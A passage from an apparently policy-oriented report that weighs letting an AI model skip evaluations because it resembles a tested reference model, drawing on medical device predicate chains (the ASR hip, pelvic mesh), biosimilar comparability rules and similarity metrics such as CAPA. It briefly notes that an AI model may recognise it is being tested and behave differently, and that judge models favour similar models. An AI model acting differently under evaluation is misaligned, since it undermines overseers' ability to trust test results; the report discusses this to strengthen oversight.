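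Devices with full premarket approval had much higher nine-year recall probabilities than devices cleared by comparison, at 32.0 per cent for any recall and 5.8 per cent for class I. FDA reserves full approval for the riskiest devices, so these figures do not show that comparison is safer, but they do show that a device can pass full review and still be recalled. Redberg, who co-wrote the hip study, told UCSF (2013) that premarket approval does not always involve a randomised trial.

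The same caution applies to a statistic that seems to count against 510(k). Of 113 recalls in FDA's most serious category from 2005 to 2009, 80 (71 per cent) involved devices cleared by comparison. But if about 98 per cent of reviewed devices take this route, they account for a smaller share of these recalls than of reviewed devices, so the procedure has not gone wrong for the average device.

### A metal hip with 95 ancestors

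In a total hip replacement, a ball on a stem in the thigh bone turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, made both the ball and the cup of its ASR XL from metal. The FDA cleared the device in July 2008 without a clinical study.

The ASR XL's clearance relied on its similarity to several older hip implants. According to RAPS, the FDA accepted that it resembled them in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball, although its ball was larger. No earlier device had combined all three features.

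Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of predicates back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 cup components. It ended with three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had stopped making all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips. Even a perfect comparison would have shown only that the ASR XL was about as good as three failed products.

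Ardaugh and colleagues call the combination of features a "split predicate". FDA's 2014 guidance rules out split predicates, but defines them as taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different intended use. A manufacturer may still combine features from several devices that share an intended use, which is closer to what DePuy did. An AI developer could similarly argue that a candidate has the architecture of one tested model and the training data of another, even though nobody had tested the two together.

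The metal surfaces wore against each other and shed particles of cobalt and chromium. *Framing the failure of medical implants* describes patients with unexplained pain and high levels of metal in their blood, and notes that blood tests could reveal a failing hip even in patients without symptoms. In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of ASR XL hips needed revision (surgery to replace the failed implant) within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

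The sister product, a resurfacing implant that caps the thigh bone instead of replacing its head, also did badly. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* gives a five-year revision rate of 10.9 per cent in Australia, compared with 4 per cent for other resurfacing implants. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips of both kinds.

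The Australian registry reported high revision rates for the ASR in 2007, a year before FDA cleared the XL version, but the comparison with older hips did not require anyone to check those rates. A trial could also have found the problem. If 13 per cent of one group and 3 per cent of the other need revision, a trial with about 110 patients in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The patients would need five years of follow-up, which is a long time to hold back a product, though Ardaugh and colleagues, as quoted by RAPS, say the excess appeared in the Australian registry after nine months.

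Like DePuy, Biomet got a hip system cleared on little evidence. FDA (2004) published a summary of the clearance with "None provided" under both clinical and non-clinical testing. FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal hips until 2016.

### From hernia repair to the pelvic floor

Surgical mesh is a synthetic net that supports weak tissue. Surgeons had used one brand, Ethicon's Mersilene, to repair hernias since 1954. In 1996 FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen Sling, a strip of mesh that supports the bladder in women with stress incontinence. Its predicate was Mersilene, which nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, as *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* points out. Boston Scientific recalled the sling in 1999, according to Drugwatch's *Vaginal Mesh Devices Released Without Clinical Trials* (2017).

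By then, other manufacturers had already cited ProteGen in their submissions, and later submissions cited those manufacturers' devices. In *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017) identified 61 devices in FDA's files whose clearance ultimately depended on ProteGen and Mersilene. They found no clinical trial evidence in any of the submissions. For the products they could match to a published randomised trial, the first trial came out a median of five years after clearance, and in one case 14 years.

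The products changed a good deal along the way. ProteGen was polyester, while later vaginal meshes are typically polypropylene, as CTV News' *Inadequate surgical mesh regulation put women at risk* notes. Mesh was used first for hernias, then for the bladder, and then for prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder or womb sag into the vagina. Each manufacturer could present its device as a variation on an earlier one, but a prolapse mesh does a different job from a hernia mesh, in a different part of the body.

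Zargar and Carr mapped the wider family of surgical meshes, starting from 77 that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh in this group cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over an average of seven generations. Of the 400 older devices in the network, 97 per cent descended from six that were on sale before 1976. Mersilene had 183 descendants, and ProteGen's clearance number had 103. Only one of the new meshes cited a pre-1976 device directly, so a reviewer who checked only the listed predicates would rarely have seen how old and sparse the underlying evidence was.

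The harm took years to become clear. The FDA issued a warning in 2008 after more than 1,000 reports of serious side effects, according to *Management of Mesh Complications after SUI and POP Repair*. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* summarises the trial results. In one trial of 389 women, the repair succeeded after a year in 61 per cent of those with mesh and 35 per cent of those without, but mesh caused more bladder injuries and bleeding. A 2016 review of the trials found that women with mesh had fewer repeat operations for prolapse, but were 2.4 times as likely to need further surgery for some pelvic floor problem. About 8 per cent had an operation for exposed mesh.

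Mesh helped some women, and others might have accepted the risks had they known them. The earliest patients could not weigh the trade-off because nobody had measured it. Heneghan, Aronson and colleagues (2017) report in *Transvaginal mesh failure* that there were more than 100,000 legal cases by late 2017. They find the evidence on bladder slings fairly reassuring, unlike the evidence on prolapse mesh. Both kinds of product descend from the same earlier devices, so FDA could not have predicted from ancestry which would turn out well.

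The FDA's later attempt to get the missing evidence mostly failed. In 2012 it ordered manufacturers to study meshes that were already on sale. Of the 119 orders Heneghan and colleagues examined, 79 were for devices the manufacturer stopped selling, and 26 no longer applied because the manufacturer changed the device's approved purpose. By March 2017 only seven studies were under way, and none had reported results. An AI regulator that allows early release in return for later tests could have the same problem, because a developer can retire the reference model while its descendants stay in use.

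FDA moved prolapse mesh into class III in 2016. In April 2019, FDA ordered the two remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina because they had not shown reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective.

### Recalled predicates and later recalls

FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, to review 510(k). In July 2011 the institute's committee concluded that the procedure could not test safety and effectiveness as long as the law required only substantial equivalence. It advised FDA to design a replacement instead of modifying the procedure. It said it lacked the data to judge whether devices already on sale were safe. FDA replied that it was open to improvements but did not think the procedure should be eliminated. It has since written the 2014 guidance and drafted further advice on when a manufacturer should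 include clinical data.

Two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2023 supplied some of the missing data. *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart et al., 2023) covers 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, and uses software to extract their predicates from public documents. By the end of 2020, 11.4 per cent of the devices had had a class I or class II recall. The probability of such a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher for devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none. This increase is large but imprecisely estimated (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points), partly because only 0.8 per cent of devices cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls.

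Everhart and colleagues also found more recalls among devices that cited more predicates, and slightly fewer where the newest predicate was older. The second result may be because there has been more time to find faults in an older predicate, or because older types of device are simpler.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 cleared devices that had a class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates could be identified, 56 (44 per cent) had cited a predicate with a class I recall of its own. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a class I recall themselves (confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

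Neither study shows that citing a recalled predicate causes the later recall. A device may inherit a design flaw from its predicate, but some kinds of device are also more dangerous or get more attention from FDA, and matching may not fully remove these differences. The cause matters less to a regulator deciding whether to grant a lighter review, because trouble with one device suggests a risk in similar devices either way. The EU code's rule on incidents involving similar models follows the same logic.

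### Why equivalence does not chain

US law requires a new device to be as safe as its predicate, but no test can show that two failure rates are exactly the same. A reviewer will accept some small differences and miss others. Suppose each device's failure rate can be up to 5 per cent higher than its predecessor's. After ten generations, the rate could be 63 per cent higher than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). After seven, the average that Zargar and Carr found for mesh, it could be 41 per cent higher. If FDA compared every device with the first one, the limit would stay at 5 per cent.

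This is the worst case. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by about 5 per cent, they would partly cancel out, and the typical drift after ten steps would be about 5 × √10, or 16 per cent. But manufacturers do not change their products at random. If each one makes its device a little cheaper or quicker to implant but slightly less reliable, the losses in reliability will add up.

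Each step is also too small to detect without a very large study. If the original device fails in 4 per cent of patients, the next may fail in 4.2 per cent. Researchers would need about 150,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. The tenth successor may fail in 6.5 per cent of patients, and about 1,200 patients per group would be enough to distinguish it from the original. A fixed reference therefore limits the drift and makes it much easier to detect. Anthropic's comparison rule of October 2024 had the same advantage.

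A fixed reference does become outdated. A device designed decades later may differ from it too much for a useful comparison, and then only a full review can provide a new starting point. FDA's guidance also describes a partial solution for blood glucose meters. The manufacturer checks the new meter against a well-validated laboratory instrument, and the predicate's accuracy was measured the same way. Because the laboratory standard doesn't change with each new meter, a reviewer can see whether errors are growing from one generation to the next.

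### Stricter equivalence in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, also lets a manufacturer rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but it defines equivalence more narrowly. The two devices must be similar in design and in how they work (technical equivalence). They must use the same materials in contact with the same tissues for a similar length of time (biological equivalence). They must also serve the same clinical purpose at the same site in the body, in similar patients (clinical equivalence). Any remaining differences must not cause a clinically significant difference in safety or performance.

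ProteGen would almost certainly have failed this test, because a hernia mesh does not support the bladder. A manufacturer of polypropylene mesh would also have had trouble citing a polyester mesh.

The regulation is stricter for implants and class III devices. With some exceptions, a manufacturer that relies on a competitor's device instead of running its own clinical study needs a contract giving it full and continuing access to the competitor's technical file. The competitor's original clinical evaluation must also have met the regulation's requirements. DePuy could hardly have met these conditions with hips that had been out of production for decades. The AI code has a similar rule on access to information but does not require the earlier evaluation for older models.

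Europe adopted these rules after its own failures, as both the ASR hip and prolapse mesh were sold there under earlier, looser laws. Europe was also less open than the FDA. The private bodies that certify devices there did not publish their files, so Heneghan and colleagues could not repeat their search. The FDA's procedure allowed weak evidence, but it left records that outsiders could follow.

Manufacturers have complained about the cost and delay of European certification. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree before the changes can take effect.

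### AI devices and the Harrison.ai petition

FDA already applies 510(k) to AI medical software. The consultancy Innolitics counted 27 authorisations of AI devices in *April 2026* (2026), of which 26 were 510(k) clearances and one was a De Novo. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Most of these products do one narrow task, such as flagging a suspicious spot on a scan, so they are much easier to compare than general-purpose models.

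In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai asked FDA for a larger concession, described in Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Under the proposal, a manufacturer with one clearance for radiology software that detects or diagnoses disease could release later products of these kinds without a new 510(k). A separate exemption would apply the same principle to software that sorts urgent scans from routine ones. In return, the manufacturer would monitor its products after release, train users and publish more information.

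In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai points to a real problem. It describes software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, but the company's nine US clearances cover 13 indications across chest X-rays and brain scans. Hospitals in other countries already use such broad tools. Harrison.ai, which has an obvious commercial interest in the issue, argues that American patients lose out, particularly in rural areas with few radiologists.

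FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026, arguing that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). Most of the more than 45 public comments had also opposed the petition.

The letter's central argument is that a clearance is a judgement about one device compared with one predicate. Carey quotes FDA as saying that a past clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind even that device, let alone a future one. A team that has built software to find lung nodules may not know how to collect a representative set of brain scans or establish the correct diagnosis for each. FDA also objected to treating detection and diagnosis as interchangeable, because they need different tests. And the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate a manufacturer's plan for monitoring its own product.

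FDA supported this with its own records. It had first put on hold every submission it cleared over several years for one category of radiology software, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of these manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai draws the opposite conclusion, that if everyone fails at first, the requirements may be wrong.

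The figure supports FDA's narrower point that experience with one product does not prevent mistakes in testing the next. It can't show that experience is worthless, because FDA put everyone's submissions on hold and the figure does not indicate whether experienced companies made fewer or smaller mistakes. It also does not show that the products themselves were unsafe.

The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans, in which the agency agrees in advance to specified future updates. Harrison.ai replied that these plans don't solve its problem, because a tool that detects many findings would still require the same evidence.

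The petition also claimed that radiologists would easily notice changes that made the software less safe or effective. FDA rejected this because the correct diagnosis is often unknown when a doctor reads the scan. For example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software was right about a suspicious mammogram.

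## Comparability and biosimilar medicines

Device regulators compare what two products are for and how they work, while regulators of biologic medicines compare the molecules themselves and increasingly accept a close match in place of a clinical trial. This is the nearest medical precedent for letting internal similarity between two AI models replace a full evaluation.

### Why nobody can copy a biologic exactly

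A biologic, such as insulin or an antibody that treats cancer or arthritis, is a medicine that comes from living organisms. Manufacturers usually put a gene into cells, grow the cells in large tanks and purify the protein the cells produce. Chemists can make identical copies of a small molecule such as aspirin, which has 21 atoms. An antibody has roughly 20,000 atoms, and the cells attach chains of sugars to it in patterns that depend on the type of cell and the conditions in the tank. One vial therefore contains many slightly different versions of the protein, and the next batch from the same factory contains them in different proportions.

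A company that copies aspirin can show that its version has the same active ingredient, but one that copies a biologic can show only a close resemblance, so regulators call its product a biosimilar. US law, as set out in FDA's *Development of Therapeutic Protein Biosimilars* (2025), requires the copy to be "highly similar" to the original (the reference product), apart from minor differences in inactive components, and to have "no clinically meaningful differences" from it in safety, purity or potency.

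Regulators first developed this kind of comparison for manufacturers that change their own processes. A manufacturer may move to a bigger tank or replace its stock of cells, and either change could alter the protein. Repeating the clinical trials every time would be impractical. In 1996 FDA explained how a manufacturer could show that its product was comparable before and after a change. FDA has since approved many changes without new animal or human data, though sometimes the laboratory results left doubts and FDA asked for more data.

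According to the European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026), ICH Q5E, the international guideline on such changes, requires the two versions to be highly similar but not identical. Existing knowledge must also be "sufficiently predictive" to ensure that any differences do no harm. For the same assurance, the AI argument relies on its third premise, that similarity preserves whatever made the reference model acceptable.

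Comparing a product with a competitor's is harder than comparing it with an earlier version of itself. FDA notes that a manufacturer changing its own process knows that process and its limits, while the maker of a biosimilar has no direct knowledge of how its competitor makes the original. FDA therefore usually expects more data from the biosimilar maker. An AI developer has a similar advantage when it compares a new model with its own earlier one rather than with a rival's.

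### From the laboratory to the bloodstream

The maker of a biosimilar starts by buying the original and measuring it. EMA recommends testing at least 10 batches of the original, and often 15 to 30, along with six or more batches of the copy. The maker lists the product's attributes, such as its amino acid sequence, folding, sugars, impurities and how strongly it binds to its target, then ranks them by how much they matter to patients.

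The ranking depends on knowing how the medicine works. Some cancer antibodies work partly by marking tumour cells for immune cells to destroy. A sugar called fucose, attached at one spot on the antibody, weakens this effect, so a small change in the proportion of antibodies without it can change the drug's potency. Many antibodies also lose an amino acid called lysine from one end, which scientists know to be harmless. The company therefore has to match the fucose closely but can tolerate a difference in the lysine.

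For attributes measured as numbers, the company usually bases the acceptable range on how much the original varies between batches. The range is the average of the original's batches, plus or minus a chosen multiple of their standard deviation. If the original's potency averages 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and the multiplier is 2, every batch of the copy should fall between 92 and 108. This range makes sense because patients have already taken batches of the original that vary this much. The company may use a larger multiplier for less important attributes.

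EMA also limits which differences a company can justify. A different amino acid sequence rules out biosimilarity, and a company generally cannot use other data to justify a confirmed difference in the most critical attributes. If a sensitive test finds a difference, a less sensitive test that misses it is usually not enough to dismiss it. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose internal comparison found a worrying difference could not dismiss it by citing equal benchmark scores.

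Researchers next run a pharmacokinetic study, giving people the two products and measuring the drug in their blood over time. This can reveal basic mistakes. EMA has seen several products fail to match the original's blood levels because the two contained different amounts of protein, which the companies discovered only later. It advises companies to measure the original's protein content instead of trusting the label.

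In the same study, researchers check whether people develop antibodies against the medicine, because these antibodies can stop it working or cause dangerous reactions. Until recently, most companies then had to run a comparative efficacy trial, which tests whether the copy treats patients as well as the original.

### How close is close enough

To decide whether two sets of blood levels match, researchers usually compare the total exposure to the drug over time and its peak level. For each measure, they divide the average for the copy by the average for the original and calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the ratio. The copy passes only if each interval lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. The upper limit is 1 divided by the lower one, so the result is the same whichever average is divided by the other.

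Suppose two companies test copies of the same medicine and both find a ratio of 0.95. The first company's copy passes with an interval from 0.86 to 1.05, while the second's fails with an interval from 0.78 to 1.16, because the true ratio could plausibly be below 0.80. The second company has too little data to pass, but its result does not show that its copy is worse. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for ratios, its interval is twice as wide, so it would need about four times as many volunteers to match the first company's precision.

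Both intervals include 1, so an ordinary significance test at the matching level would find no difference in either study. But that does not show equivalence, because a small enough study is likely to miss even a large difference. The equivalence rule instead amounts to two tests, one to rule out a ratio of 0.80 or less and one to rule out a ratio of 1.25 or more, each with a 5 per cent risk of error. A copy whose true ratio is 0.80 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and testing fewer volunteers makes it harder for a company to show equivalence.

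A very large study might estimate the ratio at 0.95, with an interval from 0.91 to 0.99. The products would then almost certainly differ, but the copy would still pass because the difference is too small to matter.

The EU code could add this protection to its benchmark condition for AI models, which a developer may find easier to meet with a shorter test. Suppose the code required the 90 per cent interval to stay within five percentage points. The two models in the earlier example, which scored equally on 200 questions, would then fail because the interval would extend about eight points either way.

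Regulators cannot derive the margin from statistics alone, however. They settled on 80 to 125 per cent because they judged that a difference of about a fifth in exposure rarely matters to patients, and they use narrower limits for some drugs where a small overdose is dangerous. For an AI model, somebody would have to judge how large a difference matters for each risk.

### Dropping the efficacy trial

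FDA estimates that a comparative efficacy trial costs $24 million on average and takes one to three years. This expense and delay discourage competition. According to the agency, only about 10 per cent of the biologics that will lose patent protection in the next decade have a biosimilar in development. When no biosimilar exists, patients who cannot afford the original go without it, so requiring an unnecessary trial can also do harm.

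FDA's 2015 guidance expected a trial unless the company could justify leaving it out. In October 2025 the agency published a draft, FDA's *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025), that effectively reverses this default, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA rethinks need for comparative efficacy studies for certain biosimilars* explains. Koblitz (2025), in *The Tests They Are A-Changing*, lists the conditions under which a company should consider skipping the trial:

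1. Both products come from cell lines that each descend from a single cell, are highly pure, and are open to thorough laboratory analysis.
2. Scientists generally understand how the original's attributes affect its efficacy, and laboratory tests can measure those attributes.
3. A study of blood levels in people is feasible and clinically relevant.

The company must still assess immune reactions. Hogan Lovells notes that FDA may still want a trial for medicines that act locally, such as injections into the eye, because the amount of such a medicine in the blood is a poor measure of its effect where it acts.

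EMA adopted its own policy on 16 March 2026. To skip the trial, a company must have comprehensive knowledge of how the medicine works, detailed analysis by several independent methods, and laboratory tests of the molecule's function as well as its structure. It also needs a validated manufacturing process and a comparison plan fixed in advance. EMA will not waive the trial if the methods are not sensitive enough or nobody understands the mechanism. It says that many cell-based medicines, for example, may not qualify. The industry group BIO (2022) made a similar point about cell and gene therapies, which scientists generally cannot yet characterise well.

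The agencies base these policies on products for which they had both laboratory comparisons and trials. EMA cites several published reviews and an international workshop, and concludes that the trials generally added nothing pivotal. Biosimilars Council's *Understanding Science Behind Streamlined Biosimilar Development* (2026) cites much the same reviews, and adds that regulators rarely ask a manufacturer for an efficacy trial even after a change to a new cell line. The paper comes from a trade association whose industry would save money under these policies.

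According to FDA figures reported in *Platinum-Standard Science* (Medrano, 2025), a think-tank paper that favours the reform, laboratory comparisons had found problems that led to the rejection of 6 out of 80 applications by September 2024. Clinical studies had found one of those six problems and no others.

This is good evidence, and AI regulators have nothing like it. None of the 80 applications had a problem that only a trial revealed, but the true rate of such problems could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The applications were also a selected group, because companies presumably abandon many poor copies before applying. Companies may also take more care when they know they will face a trial.

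Trials are less sensitive than laboratory tests because doctors often prescribe enough of a medicine for its effect to level off, so a copy that is 10 per cent weaker may help almost as many patients. A laboratory test can easily detect a 10 per cent difference in binding, but laboratory tests are more sensitive only for the attributes they measure. FDA warned in September 2025, a month before the draft, that current methods may miss relevant differences between two proteins.

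The draft drew 23 comments, according to RAPS (2026). Biosimilar manufacturers broadly supported it, while PhRMA, the trade group for makers of original medicines, wanted to keep trials for complex products such as antibodies that bind to several targets. *Biosimilars* (2026), an article in the *GaBI Journal*, calls the American initiative a radical departure from established regulatory science and names EMA among the regulators that uphold the distinction between biosimilars and generics. EMA still upholds that distinction, but two months after the article appeared, it adopted much the same approach to efficacy trials as the American initiative.

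The European policy is therefore final, while FDA's page for its document still carried the label "Not for implementation" in March 2026. But the agency had already begun to waive trials. Medrano writes that in August 2025 the developer Sarfaraz Niazi reported a waiver for a copy of Stelara, an antibody for psoriasis and bowel disease. A year later, Sarah Yim, who heads FDA's biosimilars office, told a conference in Korea that the agency was moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where they are scientifically necessary, the Korean news site Newsway (2026) reported.

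FDA has also started to reduce the blood-level studies. In March 2026 it proposed accepting laboratory data in place of some of them (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study requirements*). Companies often test a copy against the European version of the original, and FDA used to expect a three-way study that also included the American version. This is no longer the default (Skadden, 2026, *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development*). The copy's link to the American product can then depend on two successive comparisons, which are much easier to check than the dozens behind a surgical mesh.

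### When the comparison failed, or nearly did

Europe's first refusal of a biosimilar came in June 2006, when EMA's scientific committee recommended against approving Alpheon, a copy of the hepatitis C medicine Roferon-A. The two products differed in their impurities, and the manufacturer, BioPartners, had not adequately validated its production process or its test for immune reactions. In the clinical trial, patients on Alpheon had more side effects than those on Roferon-A, and the disease came back in more of them after treatment. The case was fairly easy because the laboratory evidence and the trial both showed differences between the products. The agencies later found that the two kinds of evidence generally agree.

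Regulators don't always agree about how to interpret a difference found in laboratory tests. Genzyme's alglucosidase alfa replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease, a rare muscle disorder, cannot make properly. FDA approved it in 2006 as Myozyme, made in 160-litre tanks. When Genzyme moved to 2,000-litre tanks to meet demand, the sugars on the enzyme changed. FDA decided in 2008 that this was a different product and required a separate application, while European regulators accepted the product made at the larger scale under the same name.

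FDA approved the larger-scale version as Lumizyme in 2010, supported by a trial in 90 patients, but only for patients aged eight and over with the late-onset form. In 2014 it concluded that the two products were comparable and extended the approval to all ages. In hindsight, the caution delayed access to a medicine for a serious disease. But in 2008 FDA could not know whether the different sugars mattered, and babies with Pompe disease can die within a year or so without effective treatment.

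The original medicine changed in the case of trastuzumab, a breast cancer antibody that Roche sells as Herceptin. Samsung Bioepis, which spent years developing a copy called SB3, bought and tested batches of Herceptin and found that some of those expiring from about August 2018 had different sugars and were less able to recruit immune cells against tumours. The company had matched SB3 to the earlier, stronger batches.

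In a trial of about 800 patients, tumours in the breast disappeared completely in 51.7 per cent of those on SB3, a copy of Herceptin, and 42.0 per cent of those on Herceptin itself. The adjusted difference was 10.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.1 to 17.3. The top of that interval exceeded the trial's margin of 13 points, so SB3 failed by that measure because its response rate might be too far above Herceptin's. SB3 passed when the same data were expressed as a ratio, because the interval of 1.09 to 1.46 fell within the separate margin for ratios (0.785 to 1.546).

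European regulators approved SB3 in November 2017. In later follow-up, patients who had received the weaker Herceptin batches did worse than other Herceptin patients, although the groups were small and not randomized. This case supports the laboratory tests, which detected the drift and provided a plausible explanation for a puzzling trial result. It also shows why EMA advises companies to keep sampling the original medicine throughout development.

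The anaemia drug Eprex is a harder case for comparability. In 1998 its manufacturer, a Johnson & Johnson company, replaced the drug's stabiliser, human albumin, with a detergent-like substance called polysorbate 80. European regulators had worried that albumin from donated blood could transmit disease. Some kidney patients who injected the new version under the skin then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and the natural hormone it copies. Their bodies almost stopped making red blood cells, and many needed regular transfusions.

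Bennett and colleagues estimated in 2004 that this happened in 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years with the new formulation, compared with 6 for the old one. At a rate of 18, a trial that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have had about an 83 per cent chance of finding no cases, so an efficacy trial would probably have missed the problem too. Doctors found it by reporting cases after the change. The rate fell sharply once kidney patients switched to injections into a vein and hospitals took more care with storage. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory is that the polysorbate drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes, which a comparison of the active protein alone would not have revealed.

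HX575, Sandoz's copy of the same drug, is the best argument for keeping trials. European regulators approved it in 2007 for injection into a vein. Sandoz then compared HX575 with Eprex, injecting both under the skin, in a trial of 337 kidney patients. It stopped the trial in 2009 after two of the 174 patients on HX575 developed neutralising antibodies. Investigators later concluded that the antibodies probably developed because tungsten, left in some syringes by the pins used to shape the glass, had made the protein clump. European regulators accepted injections under the skin in 2016, after Sandoz had dealt with the contamination and run another study.

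Here the earlier comparison missed a fault that later showed up in patients. A blood-level study could easily have missed it too. If about 1 patient in 87 reacts, a study with 50 people on the copy has a 56 per cent chance of finding no reactions, even if it lasts long enough for antibodies to form. EMA partly addresses this by asking for repeated doses when antibodies are likely to appear late and do harm. A similar fault could still get through if it affects only some syringes, and the main protections are then reports from doctors and good control of manufacturing.

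### Would AI models meet the conditions?

Laboratory comparison can replace a trial partly because scientists understand how most of these medicines work. A protein acts by binding to receptors, and its structure determines which ones, so EMA reasons that two proteins with the same structure will have the same clinical effects. AI models fit this reasoning even better in one respect, because a model's weights and input determine what it computes, apart from randomness in choosing words and small rounding effects.

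But biochemists know that fucose matters and a missing lysine usually doesn't. AI researchers can find some internal features that influence behaviour, but they have no complete list of the ones that make a model deceptive or good at hacking. A developer therefore can't tell which internal differences are dangerous, and an overall similarity score may give most weight to harmless ones. EMA will not waive a trial when nobody understands the mechanism, so under its rules it would probably treat today's AI models like the more complex cell-based medicines.

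The tests for comparing AI models are also less mature than those for comparing proteins. A laboratory can check a protein's structure with several independent methods and then confirm that the molecule binds to its target as expected. Many measures of representational similarity exist for AI models, but they can disagree, and researchers have not calibrated them against dangerous behaviour. An AI model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which a protein cannot do. Comparing the models' internals could help with this problem, but only if the evaluator knows what to look for.

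Regulators of biologics also have evidence from decades of manufacturing changes and, in the United States, from 76 biosimilars approved by October 2025. They proposed dropping most efficacy trials only after they could see whether products that matched in the laboratory also matched in patients. AI developers have released many related models, but outsiders rarely get full evaluations of two related models and a measurement of their internal similarity. A regulator that accepted internal similarity as grounds for lighter review now would be relaxing the rules before collecting the kind of evidence that biologics regulators had.

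The reason for a change matters too. A biosimilar manufacturer tries to reproduce the original, and if it deliberately improves the molecule, it normally has to apply for approval of a new medicine. Developers usually fine-tune a model to make it behave differently from its reference, as with the contract model in the first section. Quantisation is closer to a manufacturing change because the developer wants the same model in a smaller form.

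The strongest reply is that AI models are easier to copy and test than proteins. A developer can copy a model exactly, and anyone with both files can confirm that they are identical. An unaltered copy therefore needs no similarity score, though the tools and safeguards around it may differ. Evaluators can also ask two models the same million questions without endangering patients. They could therefore build the missing record of tested pairs much faster than drug regulators built theirs, as a later section discusses.

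When tests are quick and inexpensive, however, there is also less reason to skip them. Regulators of biologics want to avoid trials that take years, cost millions and expose patients to an uncertain product, while an AI developer often wants to avoid a few weeks of work, much of which it could automate. The similarity argument is most useful for slower tests, such as those in which experts spend days trying to get past a model's safeguards.

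If an AI developer keeps the reference model's weights, evaluators can also compare a fifth-generation candidate directly with the original years later. Samsung Bioepis could not do that with Herceptin, the original trastuzumab, because the older vials had expired.

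## Similar behaviour on tests

Asking two AI models the same questions is easy, but reducing thousands of answers to a measure of behavioural similarity and deciding how much that measure reveals about risk are harder.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two such measures to help decide when a modified model counts as new under the AI Act. One compares how capable the two models are, and the other compares their answers question by question.

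### Comparing ability

An evaluator tests each model on questions of graded difficulty and estimates the level it reaches in four broad cognitive domains. These four levels are the model's capability profile. The distance between the reference's profile (R) and the candidate's (C) can be either the sum of the differences or the largest one:

- sum of differences = |R₁ − C₁| + |R₂ − C₂| + |R₃ − C₃| + |R₄ − C₄|
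- largest difference = the greatest of those four terms

Suppose the reference model is at levels 3, 3, 4 and 2 in four domains. Candidate A is half a level better in every domain, while candidate B is two levels better in the last domain and unchanged elsewhere. The differences sum to 2 for both candidates, but the largest difference is 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the sum because it reflects changes in every domain. In addition, if successive updates keep pushing each ability in the same direction, the distances between versions add up to the distance from the original, which would help a regulator track gradual drift like that which went unnoticed in surgical mesh. But a mild general improvement and a jump in one field can give the same sum, and a regulator worried about dangerous skills would care more about the jump. Four broad domains may also miss a specific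 skill such as hacking, so the evaluator would have to add a separate level for each such skill.

### Comparing answers

The other measure is chance adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA. Goel, Strüber and colleagues devised it in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) to study what happens when AI models grade or train one another. They found, for example, that a model acting as judge gives higher marks to models whose mistakes are similar to its own.

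CAPA uses multiple-choice questions, for which a model assigns a probability to each option. The evaluator works out how often the two models would pick the same option, subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In symbols, this is κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp). For questions with k options:

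- c_obs = the average over all questions of Σ p₁(o) × p₂(o)
- c_exp = p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) / (k − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The sum runs over all the options. A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

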